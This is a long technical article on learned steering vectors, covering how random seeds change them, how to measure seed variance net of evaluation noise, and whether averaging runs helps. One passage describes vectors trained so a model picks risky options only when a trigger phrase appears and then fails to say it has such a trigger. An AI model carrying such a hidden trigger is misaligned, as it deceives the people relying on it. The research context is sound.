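# Averaging and Ensembling Learned Steering Vectors to Reduce Differences Between Random Seeds

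## What a learned steering vector is and what the random seed changes

A steering vector is a list of numbers that a developer adds to a neural network's internal activity to change its behaviour, for instance to make a language model more cautious or to have it bring up a chosen subject. Some steering vectors come from a simple calculation, while others are learned through training, which adjusts the vector until the model produces the desired text. Training involves random choices, which a computer derives from a starting number called the seed. Two people who follow the same training procedure with different seeds can therefore get different vectors and different degrees of control over the model. An obvious remedy is to train several vectors and combine them. Few researchers have tested this directly on steering vectors, so much of the support for it comes from mathematics and from experiments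 that average the weights of fine-tuned networks.

### The steering equation

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer and token position it computes a vector of numbers, the activation, written h. In most current models every layer adds its result to a running total, the residual stream, and steering usually acts there. The intervention is one addition:

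h′ = h + αv

Here v is the steering vector and α is the steering strength, which scales v. Suppose an activation has only three entries, h = (2, −1, 0.5), and the steering vector is v = (0.6, 0, −0.8), which has length 1. With α = 5 the steered activation is (5, −1, −3.5). With α = −5 the activation moves in the opposite direction, to (−1, −1, 4.5). Later layers then compute from the steered activation. Real activations are much longer. A model with two billion parameters has roughly 2,000 entries at each position, according to *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026). Only the product αv affects the model, so doubling v and halving α leaves the result unchanged.

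### Computed and learned vectors

The difference-in-means vector needs no training, so it has no training seed. A developer collects texts that show a behaviour and texts that do not, records the activations at one layer, and subtracts the mean for the texts without the behaviour from the mean for the texts with it. If the mean is (3, 1, 0) with the behaviour and (1, 1, 2) without it, the vector is (2, 0, −2). The same model and texts give the same vector every time, up to rounding. Randomness affects the vector only if the developer picks the texts at random, and the effect can be small. *CircuitSteer* (2026) computes its vectors from features found by a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many separate components. Redrawing the contrasting examples gave vectors with an average cosine similarity of 0.90 on one task and 0.97 on another, where 1 means the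 same direction and 0 means a right angle.

Developers accept the extra randomness of training because learned vectors often steer better. Bao and colleagues list scores on AxBench, a benchmark that rates from 0 to 2 how well a steered model works a given concept into a fluent, relevant answer. On Gemma-2-2B, difference-in-means vectors score 0.297 and vectors learned with an ordinary language-modelling loss score 0.663. On Gemma-2-9B, the scores are 0.322 and 0.788. Training does not guarantee better steering, however, since vectors learned with α fixed at 1 score only 0.072 and 0.024 on the same two models.

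Learned vectors can point in very different directions from computed ones, so they are not simply sharper estimates of them. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained vectors to make a model treat a codename such as "City 12345" as a real city. Subtracting the activation for the codename from the activation for the city's name gives a computed vector that works well in early layers, but the learned vectors had very low cosine similarity with it. Vectors trained with different seeds also had low similarity with one another. In *ChainSearch*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) compared computed and learned directions inside a three-million-parameter model that solves arithmetic puzzles. In most parts of the network, the learned direction overlapped with the computed ones about as little as a random direction would. None of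 the directions, learned or computed, consistently improved the model's reasoning.

### One training run, step by step

Published methods for learning steering vectors differ in detail but share a training loop. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes a compact version that uses 50 question-and-answer pairs to teach a model to favour a particular animal.

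1. Freeze the model. All its weights keep their values, and the entries of v are the only numbers that training may change. Chen and colleagues start v at zero, so the first pass reproduces the unsteered model exactly.

2. Run the model on a training prompt and its desired response, with v added to the activations. Chen and colleagues add one shared vector at every token position in nearly all layers, while Bao and colleagues intervene at a single layer.

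3. Compute the loss on the response alone. For a prompt x and a response of T tokens y₁ … y_T, the loss is L(v) = −(1/T) Σ log p_v(y_t | x, y₁ … y_{t−1}), where p_v is the steered model's probability for the next token. The loss falls as the desired response becomes more probable.

4. Compute the gradient g, which gives the change in loss per small change in each entry of v, and step against it: v ← v − ηg, where η is the learning rate. If v = (0, 0, 0), g = (−0.4, 0, 0.3) and η = 1, the new vector is (0.4, 0, −0.3), with length 0.5.

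5. Enforce a limit on length, if the recipe has one. With a limit of 0.4, rescaling shrinks the vector above to (0.32, 0, −0.24). Chen and colleagues apply such a bound on every forward pass. Without one, training can lower the loss by making the vector longer as well as by turning it.

6. Repeat, then stop by a rule fixed in advance. In *How to get the best and fairest performance out of your ASR* (2026), which steers speech recognisers, each run lasts 500 steps. The researchers check the vectors every 33 steps on separate validation data and keep the set with the lowest error.

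The loss can be defined without a list of correct answers. In *Learning to Steer, Steering to See*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026) train vectors that make a model imitate a copy of itself improved by reinforcement learning. One vector per steered layer recovers over 85% of the improvement on most of their tasks.

Reinforcement learning can also train the vector itself. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) have the steered model write 16 answers to each of 128 mathematics prompts at every update, and a program checks the answers. Each answer's weight in the update is its reward minus the average reward for that prompt. If four of the 16 answers are right and a right answer earns a reward of 1, the right ones get a weight of 0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25. The update then changes the vector to make the positively weighted answers more likely.

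### What the seed decides

Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, found that both the overall scores and the individual predictions of fine-tuned language models varied significantly between seeds. What a seed can change in a steering vector depends on how the vector is trained.

| Random choice | What differs between runs | When it drops out |
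|---|---|---|
| Starting value | The point from which v sets out | v starts at zero |
| Data order | Which examples drive each update | Every update uses the whole dataset |
| Training data | Which examples or sampled texts a run sees at all | All runs share one fixed dataset |
| Dropout | Which activations the procedure zeroes at random during a step | Dropout is off |
| Strength during training | The value of α at each step | α is fixed, or training adjusts it along with v |
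| Sampled outputs | The answers that reinforcement learning rewards | The target texts are fixed |

Starting values vary in current work. Wang and colleagues begin from a random vector of length 1, Bao and colleagues draw each entry from a normal distribution, and Chen and colleagues and Sinii and colleagues begin at zero. Starting at zero removes only one source of variation, and much can remain. *Invariant Atoms* (2026) compared five runs per model that all began from the same point, though these runs learned whole sets of meaning-related directions rather than steering vectors. After each direction in one run was matched with its counterpart in another, the average cosine similarity was still only 0.66 to 0.77, depending on the model.

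The training data can be a source of randomness even when every run uses the same prompts. In their main experiment, Chen and colleagues had a steered model write sequences of numbers, then tried to recover its steering vector by training a new one on those sequences. When the training target was the steered model's full probability distribution over next tokens, a few hundred sequences were enough to recover the vector almost exactly. When the target was the single token the model had sampled, recovery stayed well short of that even with tens of thousands of sequences. Averaging out the sampling noise requires fresh samples rather than more training on the same ones. Two runs trained on the same sampled text therefore share its noise, and combining their vectors will not remove it.

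A seed setting may also fail to control all the randomness in training. *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026) reports results over three seeds for an add-on to a vision-language model. The seed changed the starting weights and the dropout, but because of a configuration fault it did not affect how the data was shuffled. All three runs read the examples in the same order, so the reported spread does not include variation from data order.

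Fixing the seed does not always make a run repeatable. *GSLM2* (2026) reports training a speech model eight times with the same seed. The results still varied, but their variance was less than a tenth of the variance between different seeds on every reported measure. Repeating runs with the same seed is an easy way to check that a difference between seeds is more than the computational noise that remains when the seed is fixed.

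### Randomness when the model writes

A trained steering vector is a fixed list of numbers, but the steered model can still answer the same prompt in many ways because language models usually pick each token at random according to its probability. This sampling has its own seed, separate from the training seed. Sinii and colleagues average their results over three evaluation seeds, which makes the score of a given vector more precise but doesn't show what a retrained vector would have scored. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026), a study of image generators, reports the two seeds separately, stating that each fit in one set used one training seed and one sampling seed. A phrase such as "averaged over three seeds" is ambiguous unless the writer says which seed changed.

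### Adapters and representation fine-tuning

Steering vectors are the simplest of a wider group of learned interventions, and the others are harder to average. A low-rank adapter, or LoRA, changes a weight matrix by adding the product BA of two thin matrices (times a fixed scale). Averaging the products of two runs gives ½(B₁A₁ + B₂A₂). Averaging the factors and then multiplying gives ¼(B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁), which contains cross terms that neither run learned. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) derives the general formula and merges the products for that reason. If one run ends with A = B = 1 and another with A = B = −1, both have learned the same update, BA = 1, but their averaged factors are zero, so the merged update is also zero. In larger adapters the factors can differ by any rotation, and *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026)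 uses rotations to align independently trained adapters before averaging them.

Representation fine-tuning has a similar problem. Its best-known form, LoReFT, comes from *ReFT* (2024) and edits an activation as follows:

h′ = h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

The rows of R are perpendicular and have length 1, and they define the few directions in which the edit can act. Flipping the signs of R, W and b together leaves the edit unchanged, so two runs can learn the same intervention with opposite parameters, which average to zero. The average of two valid R matrices also generally does not have perpendicular rows. *FedReFT* (Siddika, Hossen and colleagues, 2025) mixes LoReFT parameters from users with different tasks and restores this property after every mix.

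A plain steering vector avoids this problem. The model is frozen, so entry 500 of v refers to the same coordinate of the same activation in every run, and adding the mean of two vectors shifts the activation by the mean of their two shifts. If training adjusts α as well as v, as in the method of Bao and colleagues, the average should be taken over the products αv. For example, suppose one run ends with α = 10 and v = (0.3, 0), and another with α = 2 and v = (0, 1.5). The shifts αv are (3, 0) and (0, 3), with mean (1.5, 1.5). Averaging α and v separately gives 6 × (0.15, 0.75) = (0.9, 4.5), which gives the second run much more weight.

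### Three kinds of unreliability

"Unreliable" has several meanings in writing on steering. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) uses "reliability" for both stability under repeated trials and stability under varied inputs, and "generalization" for settings absent from training. When combining runs, it is better to keep all three separate.

A steering vector can be unreliable across seeds, meaning that retraining gives a vector that works better or worse, or across prompts, meaning that one fixed vector works on some prompts and fails on others of the same kind. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied unreliability across prompts using difference-in-means vectors on 36 sets of two-choice questions. The steering effect varied from question to question, and earlier work that Braun reviews found it to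 be negligible or even reversed on some questions. Seeds cannot be the cause, because difference-in-means vectors have no training seed. Braun found steering more reliable for behaviours where the activation differences between paired examples mostly point the same way, and suspects that a single fixed direction is too simple for the rest.

A learned steering vector can work on the task it was trained on but fail to generalize to new kinds of prompt. Wang and colleagues trained vectors that made a model choose risky options only when a trigger phrase was present. The steered model was almost always right on unseen examples of the same task, but it did worse than the original model on the real test, which asked whether it had such a trigger.

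Combining runs most directly addresses the variation across seeds. It will not remove a weakness that every run shares, such as a group of prompts on which all the vectors steer opposite to the intended direction. Combining can help more when the runs fail on different prompts, which is plausible given the results of Zhou and colleagues on individual predictions.

There are three main ways to combine training runs. A vector average replaces the learned vectors with their mean, so the model still runs once per answer. An output ensemble runs the model once with each vector and merges the predictions. A shared subspace keeps only the few directions that account for most of what the vectors have in common.

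## Measuring how much results vary between seeds

Combining runs can help only if the runs really differ, and their scores make them look more different than they are. Each score comes from a limited set of prompts, so two equally good vectors will rarely get the same score. Measuring seed variance therefore requires training with several seeds and then correcting for scoring error.

### Running the comparison

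Everything except the seed should stay fixed, including the training examples, the layer, the number of steps, the distribution of starting values and the tuning budget. If one run uses the best of 14 steering strengths and another uses a default, part of the difference between them comes from the tuning.

The repeated runs should use seeds that were not used to choose the settings. A lucky seed can make a setting look good, and the best of ten normally distributed scores is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. *Topological Steering* (2026) reports five runs of the best configuration from an earlier search, with only the seed changed. The method's gains over a difference-in-means baseline, on a score that separates refusals from other responses, ranged from 0.0075 to 0.0127, with a mean of 0.0092 and a standard deviation of 0.0022. All five gains were positive, so it looks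 more certain that the method beats the baseline than by how much.

Every run should then answer the same held-out prompts with the same decoding settings, and the same judge should score the answers. It helps to keep the result for each prompt as well as the total, because the total doesn't show whether two vectors succeed on the same prompts. Two vectors that each succeed on 70% of prompts might agree on every prompt or on as few as 40% of them.

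A useful report gives the number of runs, the mean score, the standard deviation and the worst score. Runs whose training broke down stay in the results as failures. The worst score matters because a developer who trains only once might get that vector, but rare failures are easy to miss with only a few runs. If one seed in ten gives a useless vector, the chance of seeing no failures is 73% with three runs (0.9³) and 35% with ten. It takes 22 runs to have a 90% chance of seeing at least one.

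Bao and colleagues needed about 1.5 minutes to train one vector on Gemma-2-2B with the ordinary language-modelling loss. At that rate, ten seeds would take about 15 minutes, plus scoring time.

Steering vectors can score similarly while pointing in different directions. In *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering*, gains from three training seeds differed by at most 0.011 on 256 prompts that test whether an image generator can write legible text. Two vectors fitted to that task from different starting points also reached nearly the same gain, but their cosine similarity was only 0.33. Anyone planning to average vectors therefore needs to know both how much the scores vary and how far apart the directions are.

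### Subtracting the evaluation noise

Let pᵢ be the success rate that run i would have on an unlimited supply of prompts. A test gives xᵢ = pᵢ + eᵢ, where eᵢ is the error from using a limited number. The errors average zero whatever the value of pᵢ, so the two variances add:

observed variance = seed variance + evaluation noise

For pass-or-fail scoring on m independently drawn prompts, the evaluation noise is p(1 − p)/m. At a success rate of 70% on 200 prompts, this is 0.7 × 0.3 / 200 = 0.00105. Its square root, the standard error, is 3.2 percentage points. Suppose the runs' scores have a standard deviation of 5 points. The seed spread is then

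√(5² − 3.24²) = √14.5 ≈ 3.8 points.

The subtraction has to use variances, since subtracting 3.2 from 5 directly would give 1.8 instead of 3.8. With 800 prompts per run, the standard error would fall to 1.6 points and the observed spread to about 4.1. Adding more prompts would bring the spread closer to 3.8, but reducing it below that would require changing the vectors or the training.

Subtracting the sampling variance sometimes leaves no detectable variance between vectors. *Genesis Steering* (2026) lists success rates for steering vectors labelled as random draws, with standard errors that correspond to 100 prompts each. In one condition, five of these vectors scored 75%, 67%, 75%, 68% and 76%. Their standard deviation is 4.3 points, while the standard error at their mean of 72% is 4.5. The estimated variance between vectors is therefore slightly negative, so any real variance is too small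 to detect. The nine-point gap between the best and worst vectors is about what five equally good ones would produce by chance.

### When all runs share the prompts

The formula p(1 − p)/m assumes that each run gets its own random prompts. Sharing the prompts makes the comparison fairer but changes the noise. The result of run i on prompt j splits into four parts:

yᵢⱼ = μ + sᵢ + dⱼ + rᵢⱼ

Here μ is the overall mean, sᵢ is how much better or worse run i is than average, and dⱼ is how easy prompt j is. The remainder rᵢⱼ covers prompts that suit one vector more than another and any randomness in the answers. With separate prompts, the observed variance between runs is Var(s) + [Var(d) + Var(r)]/m. With shared prompts, an unusually easy set raises every run's score equally, so Var(d) drops out and leaves Var(s) + Var(r)/m. Subtracting the full p(1 − p)/m would then underestimate the spread between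 seeds.

The results for individual prompts can be used to calculate how much noise variance to subtract. Suppose run A succeeds on 150 of 200 shared prompts and run B on 140. On 20 prompts only A succeeds, and on 10 only B does. The difference is 5 points, and its variance is [(20 + 10) − (20 − 10)²/200]/200² = 0.00074, for a standard error of 2.7 points, compared with 4.5 points if the runs had used separate prompts. Half of the 0.00074 belongs to each run, which gives a noise of 1.9 points per run. If every pair of runs in the earlier example had this much noise, the seed spread would be √(25 − 3.7) ≈ 4.6 points instead of 3.8. With more than two runs, the same calculation uses the average over all pairs.

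Two other conditions in *Genesis Steering* fit this pattern. The same five vectors had standard deviations of 1.8 and 1.3 points, but testing each vector on separate prompts would give noise of about 3.3 and 2.4 points. Testing them all on the same prompts would explain the smaller spread, although five vectors are too few to rule out chance.

If the model always picks its most probable token (greedy decoding) and the scoring is also deterministic, repeating the test gives identical scores. The observed spread is then exact for those prompts, and the correction matters only for conclusions about new prompts. If the runs share a set of prompts that happens to be easy, every run's score is too high, and training more seeds will not correct the mean.

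### How little three runs reveal

A standard deviation calculated from a few runs is very uncertain. If n scores come from a normal distribution with true standard deviation σ, and s is the sample standard deviation, then (n − 1)s²/σ² follows a chi-square distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. The 95% confidence interval for σ extends from s√((n − 1)/b) to s√((n − 1)/a), where a and b are the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of that distribution. For three runs, a = 0.0506 and b = 7.38, so the interval is from 0.52 to 6.3 times s.

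| Runs | 95% interval, as a multiple of the estimate | Interval if the estimate is 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.52 to 6.3 | 2.6 to 31 |
| 4 | 0.57 to 3.7 | 2.8 to 19 |
| 5 | 0.60 to 2.9 | 3.0 to 14 |
| 10 | 0.69 to 1.8 | 3.4 to 9.1 |
| 20 | 0.76 to 1.5 | 3.8 to 7.3 |

These intervals are for the observed spread, which includes evaluation noise. In the example with 200 separate prompts per run, after removing the 3.2 points of noise, the seed spread could be anywhere from 0 to 31 points with three runs, or from about 1.2 to 8.5 points with ten. Three runs may be enough to show that a method has a large advantage, but they give little information about its reliability.

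*Topological Steering* describes its standard deviation over five seeds, 24% of the mean gain, as modest. The 95% interval for that ratio runs from about 14% to 68%, holding the mean fixed and assuming roughly normal scores. If most seeds work and a few fail completely, the interval can be badly wrong, and a list of every run's score is more informative.

### Large spreads in AntiPaSTO

Some of the largest published differences between seeds come from a method related to steering vectors. *AntiPaSTO* (Clark, 2026) describes a method for making models more or less honest, trained on 800 pairs of prompts that differ in a persona, such as "You are honest" and "You are dishonest". The method changes weight matrices rather than activations. It breaks each matrix into input directions, output directions and strengths, and training rotates the input directions and adjusts the strengths. The results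 show that an intervention learned by gradient descent can vary widely between seeds, but vectors added to activations may vary by a different amount.

Clark tested the method on 1,360 moral dilemmas. The score, Steering F1, rewards answers that change in the intended direction, subtracts changes in the wrong direction (with a floor of zero), and penalizes changes on unrelated questions. On Gemma-3-1B, the honesty score was 31.2 ± 5.3, where the second number is the standard deviation over three seeds. Simple prompting scored 4.5 and prompts written by another model scored 13.0, so the method's advantage is large compared with the measured spread. However, three seeds give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, with a 95% interval from 2.8 to 33. In a separate study that removed parts of the method one at a time, the complete method scored only 21.4 ± 5.5 over three runs on the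 same model.

Clark gives 5 to 7 points as the typical standard deviation over three seeds, but individual values range from 3.0 for responsibility to 15.1 for friendliness. This range is only weak evidence that some values are harder to steer consistently. If all six tested values had the same true spread and scores were normally distributed, the largest three-seed estimate would still be at least five times the smallest about 40% of the time. Clark attributes the high variance on some values to small sets of test questions, which would make it evaluation noise.

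The friendliness result also shows why the worst run matters. Clark counts it as a win, with a mean of 12.8 against 6.9 for simple prompting, but at least one of the three seeds did worse than simple prompting. Scores cannot be negative, so three scores with a mean of 12.8 and a standard deviation of 15.1 must include one of at least 29 and one no higher than about 4.

Clark found that the same configuration could succeed with one seed and fail with another. The problem was worse with larger models, and most random starting points failed above four billion parameters. The score of 43.9 for Gemma-3-12B is the best result from an exploratory search, so it is not comparable with the smaller model's three-seed mean of 31.2.

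Steering towards one end of the honesty scale often damages a model's fluency more than steering towards the other. Clark used 500 runs on several models to check whether the more damaging direction was a stable property of each question. It was consistent across seeds for only 8% of questions. Clark finds this encouraging, since better initialization might fix a problem caused by unlucky starting points. Some Qwen3 models did show a consistent tilt on average, so the seed is not the only cause. Even the meaning of α = +1 can switch between honest and dishonest from one seed to the next, so signs must be aligned before averaging such runs.

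### Small spreads in averages over many tasks

*Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues, 2026) reports much less variation between seeds. Its method, CLAS, takes a fixed direction at each layer and learns how strongly to apply it to each activation, so it tests learned strengths rather than learned directions. The paper also compares CLAS with two methods that do learn directions, LoRA and a version of representation fine-tuning (ReFT). Each figure below is the mean accuracy over 11 tasks, with the standard deviation over four seeds.

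| Model | CLAS | LoRA | ReFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 86.52 ± 0.59 | 72.09 ± 0.54 | 70.09 ± 0.39 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 88.34 ± 0.26 | 71.73 ± 1.25 | 77.27 ± 0.44 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82.68 ± 0.65 | 74.25 ± 0.88 | 65.95 ± 0.81 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 56.46 ± 1.64 | 56.84 ± 0.63 | 56.89 ± 1.70 |

These spreads, from about 0.3 to 1.7 points, are much smaller than Clark's, but each score is an average over 11 separately trained tasks, so a lucky run on one task can offset an unlucky run on another. If the variation is independent across tasks and equally large on each, the standard deviation for one task is √11 ≈ 3.3 times that of the average, or roughly 0.9 to 5.6 points. If all the variation came from a single task, that task's spread would be 11 times the published figure, or nearly 19 points in the largest case. If all tasks rose and fell together, averaging would not reduce the spread.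 Determining which case applies would require results for each task and seed.

Evaluation noise is hard to separate from seed variation here. Each task has 50 test prompts, for a total of 550. If each run had used a new random sample of 550 prompts, the noise for CLAS on Qwen2.5-7B would be about 1.5 points, well above the observed variation of 0.59. The observed figure is probably lower because the runs shared test prompts and used greedy decoding, which removed most of that noise from the comparison.

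It is also unclear what the seed changed for CLAS. Its learned parameters start at zero and each update uses all ten training examples, so neither starting values nor data order can explain the variation between seeds. The variation could come from the choice of examples, the language model that judges many of the answers, or computational noise.

Even small differences between seeds can change how methods rank. On Llama-3.2-1B, Hsu and colleagues also report a single set of results in which CLAS beats LoRA by 58.9 to 56.8, but over four seeds the three methods score within half a point of one another, too close to rank. On Qwen2.5-7B, CLAS leads LoRA by 14 points, which is far too large a gap to be due to the seed.

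### Mixed seeds and the size of the starting vector

In Bao and colleagues' tuning experiments with added vectors, the same seed (42, 43 or 44) controls the order of the training data, the starting vector and the sampling of the steered model's answers. The standard deviations they plot across seeds therefore combine differences between vectors with differences between answers from the same vector. Separating the two requires scoring each trained vector with several sampling seeds. If a vector's scores on the same prompts have variance w across k sampling seeds, their mean has a sampling variance of w/k. Subtracting w/k from the variance of these means across vectors gives an estimate of how much the vectors themselves differ in score.

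Bao and colleagues retrained an existing kind of steering vector on Gemma-2-9B and scored it by randomly splitting ten test instructions in half, choosing the strength on one half and measuring performance on the other. Over ten seeds, the mean score was 0.877 out of 2, with a standard deviation of 0.021. Individual scores ranged from 0.831 to 0.906, which they attribute to the random split. Their own training method scored 0.886 on the same test. That lead of 0.009 is less than half a standard deviation, so it could easily come from the split.

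Their main benchmark uses one seed for each of up to 500 concepts. They argue that seed effects even out over so many concepts. This is reasonable for the average score, since averaging over 500 concepts shrinks independent variation by a factor of √500 ≈ 22. But a developer who wants a vector for one concept gets no such reduction. The benchmark can't measure how much results for a single concept vary between seeds, because with one run per concept, a low score could come from an unlucky seed or a difficult concept. The ± figures in their benchmark results are standard deviations across concepts, so they don't measure variation between seeds either.

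The length of the random starting vector also affects the results. Bao and colleagues give its n random entries a variance of λ/n, which makes its typical length √λ. They compared λ = 1 with λ = 8, or lengths of about 1 and 2.8. The longer start did not improve vectors that act on every token. For vectors that act on only a few prompt tokens, it raised the score for expressing the target concept in most settings. Both kinds of vector worked best with moderately large initial strengths. A comparison between seeds should therefore fix and report both the starting length and the initial strength, since a spread measured with one starting length may not hold for another.

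## Why different seeds can find different vectors for the same behaviour

Two training runs can reach the same score with different vectors because the loss depends only on what a vector does to the model's output. Any part of the vector that doesn't affect the output can take any value, so averaging these parts across runs is harmless. Vectors from different runs may also change the output in different ways that earn the same score, and averaging those vectors could be harmful.

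### Directions with no effect on the output

For each prompt x, the model computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary, a score that it then converts into a probability. The Jacobian J(x) is a table of sensitivities. Its entry in row i and column j gives the change in logit i per small change in entry j of the activation. To first order, steering changes the logits o by

o(x, αv) − o(x, 0) ≈ αJ(x)v

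Suppose a direction u satisfies J(x)u = 0. Then J(x)(v + u) = J(x)v, so v and v + u give the same logits and the same loss. These directions form the null space of J(x). If the activation has d entries and r independent directions affect the logits, the null space has d − r dimensions.

Gradient descent leaves the component of v along u at its initial value. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss with respect to v is αJᵀe, where e is the gradient with respect to the logits. Its component along u is α(Ju)ᵀe, which is zero because Ju = 0, so no update moves v along u. This is exact only for plain gradient descent with a constant J. Adam rescales each entry of the gradient separately, which can move v along u. Weight decay shrinks every entry of v slightly at each step, so it gradually removes the component left over from initialization.

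### A two-dimensional example

Take an activation with two entries and a single output number with J = (2, 1), and let α = 1. Training penalizes the squared difference between the output change and a target of 4, so every vector with 2v₁ + v₂ = 4 is a perfect solution. The null direction is (1, −2), because 2 × 1 − 2 = 0. Three starting vectors give three solutions:

| Starting vector | Final vector | Output change | What training added |
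|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (1.6, 0.8) | 4 | (1.6, 0.8) |
| (0.4, −0.8) | (2, 0) | 4 | (1.6, 0.8) |
| (−1.6, 3.2) | (0, 4) | 4 | (1.6, 0.8) |

The last two final vectors are at right angles but have the same effect. Training added the same vector each time, so the two differ only because they started from different vectors. Their midpoint, (1, 2), also gives an output change of 4, so there is no loss barrier (a rise in loss on the straight line between two solutions).

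Training can also leave a vector close to its starting value along directions that affect the output only weakly. With a squared-error loss, T steps of gradient descent leave a fraction (1 − ησ²)ᵀ of the initial error along a direction, where η is the learning rate and σ is the output's sensitivity to that direction. If ησ² = 0.01, 500 steps leave 0.7% of the error. A direction with a tenth of that sensitivity has ησ² = 0.0001 and keeps 95%. Longer training would eventually remove the remaining error, but a run of ordinary length may stop well before then.

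### One prompt or every prompt

Training uses many prompts, and each has its own Jacobian. Suppose a second prompt has J = (1, 1) and a target of 3. The vector must now satisfy both 2v₁ + v₂ = 4 and v₁ + v₂ = 3, so the only solution is (1, 2), whereas either prompt alone would allow a whole line of solutions. If the second prompt instead had J = (4, 2) and a target of 8, it would add no new constraint and the original line would remain. The vector can vary freely only along directions in the null space of every training prompt's Jacobian.

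Wang and colleagues add the vector to the output of one part of a layer, just before a normalization step that rescales its input to a standard length. Making that output slightly longer changes nothing afterwards, apart from the effect of a tiny constant in the formula, so the output's own direction is a null direction for that prompt. But the output points in a different direction for each prompt, so a direction that is null for one prompt generally affects the others.

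It is much less clear how large the shared null space is in a real model. *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) uses the null-space argument to conclude that infinitely many steering vectors have the same effect. A typical model that Venkatesh and Kurapath discuss has about 50,000 logits and 4,000 activation entries, so J could have rank 4,000 and no exact null space. They argue that the effective rank is far lower, and use figures of 139 out of 2,048 for Qwen2.5-3B and 57 out of 4,096 for Llama-3.1-8B.

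Even with ranks that low, the prompts might not share a null space. If each prompt depended on an unrelated set of 139 directions, 15 prompts would cover all 2,048 and leave no shared null space. But if every prompt depended on the same 139, the other 1,909 would stay unconstrained however many prompts were used. Venkatesh and Kurapath prove that more data cannot determine a vector's component in the shared null space, but their argument assumes that this space is large.

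Their estimate of the null space comes from how activations vary, not from J itself. It can be wrong because the output may be sensitive to a direction along which activations barely change. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* tested steering vectors in an image generator after removing the eight directions along which the original model's activations vary most. The vectors produced 106% of their usual gain in rendering legible text, while the eight directions alone produced 8%. Removing the top 256 of 1,536 directions left 88% of the gain. Most of the useful effect therefore lay in directions that an estimate based on activation variance could wrongly count as null.

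### Testing the non-identifiability claim

Venkatesh and Kurapath also tested their claim on the two language models, using five traits: formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. They computed a difference-in-means vector v for each trait at a middle layer, added a random perpendicular vector v⊥, and compared the trait scores of text generated with v and with v + v⊥. The differences were mostly below 0.2 standard deviations, which researchers conventionally treat as negligible. Vectors from different extraction methods had cosine similarities from −0.54 to +0.32.

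Two vectors can have the same effect even when their cosine similarity is negative. In the two-dimensional example, (4, −4) and (0, 4) both change the output by 4, although their cosine similarity is −0.71. We still need to check whether the experiment shows that this happens in a real model.

The perturbations may have been too small to show it. Each v⊥ has length 1, but the paper does not give the length of v. The longer v is, the less adding v⊥ changes its direction. If v has length L, the cosine similarity between v and v + v⊥ is L/√(L² + 1), which is 0.71 for L = 1, 0.95 for L = 3 and 0.995 for L = 10.

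An earlier version of the paper, which covered three traits, instead chose the size of the perturbation so that v + v⊥ was about as long as v. Adding a perpendicular vector always increases the length, so the perturbation must also be small unless the sum is rescaled. If the lengths differ by at most 5%, the perturbation is at most 32% as long as v, and the cosine similarity between v and v + v⊥ is at least 0.95.

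It is also unclear how much v affected the trait, because the paper reports no effect size for v against the unsteered model. Two vectors with no effect would still pass the equivalence test. The earlier version lists results of 95.6% to 101.5% for the perpendicular vector alone. If these are percentages of the score with v, a random direction scored about as well as the trait vector. This could be because neither had much effect at the strength tested.

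A larger perturbation, with v⊥ as long as v, moved the logits 54% to 105% as far as v did, so v⊥ was clearly not in the null space. Venkatesh and Kurapath suggest that these changes are diffuse and cancel out across tokens, leaving the trait score almost unchanged. This is plausible, because the trait score is a single number and quite different texts can have the same score, but it is a different explanation from the null-space argument.

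They also found that the logits under v were closer to those under v + v⊥ than to those under an unrelated random vector. We would expect this from distance alone, because if v, v⊥ and the random vector all have length L, v is L away from v + v⊥ and about 1.41L away from the random vector.

Other results in the earlier version suggest that the equivalence is limited. When the researchers extracted and tested vectors on four kinds of prompt, such as emails or ethical dilemmas, the differences between v and v + v⊥ were 0.21 to 0.63 standard deviations. Seven of the 24 differences were above 0.5, conventionally a medium-sized effect. In the main experiment, where average scores were nearly equal, the correlation between the two vectors' scores ranged from only −0.03 to 0.41. Some of that mismatch must come from random sampling of the text, and comparing two batches written with the same v would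 show how much.

In the image-generator study, the fitted vectors raised a score that predicts human preferences by 1.416 points, while random vectors of the same lengths lowered it by 4.704 points. These vectors act throughout the network, so the result may not carry over to a single vector in a language model, but it is evidence against the idea that almost any direction can be added without harm.

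Venkatesh and Kurapath's algebra holds wherever a shared null space exists. Their experiments give much weaker evidence that an effective steering vector can change greatly without changing behaviour. The experiments also use computed vectors, so they do not measure how much retraining with another seed would change a learned vector.

### Vectors retrained with new seeds

Wang and colleagues provide direct evidence on learned vectors. In one of their tasks, Gemma 3 12B is given inputs and outputs of a hidden Python function with a random six-letter codename. In testing, the model must describe the function in words or code, which it never did in training. For some functions, a learned vector added only at the codename's tokens is enough for the model to do this. The low similarity between seeds mentioned earlier comes from five training runs on one such function.

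Leftover starting values could explain part of this. Each run began from a random vector of length 1 and used no weight decay. Suppose training adds the same vector of length A in every run, and the random start survives in full at right angles to it. The cosine similarity between two runs is then A²/(A² + 1):

| Length added by training | Cosine similarity between runs |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.20 |
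| 1 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.99 |

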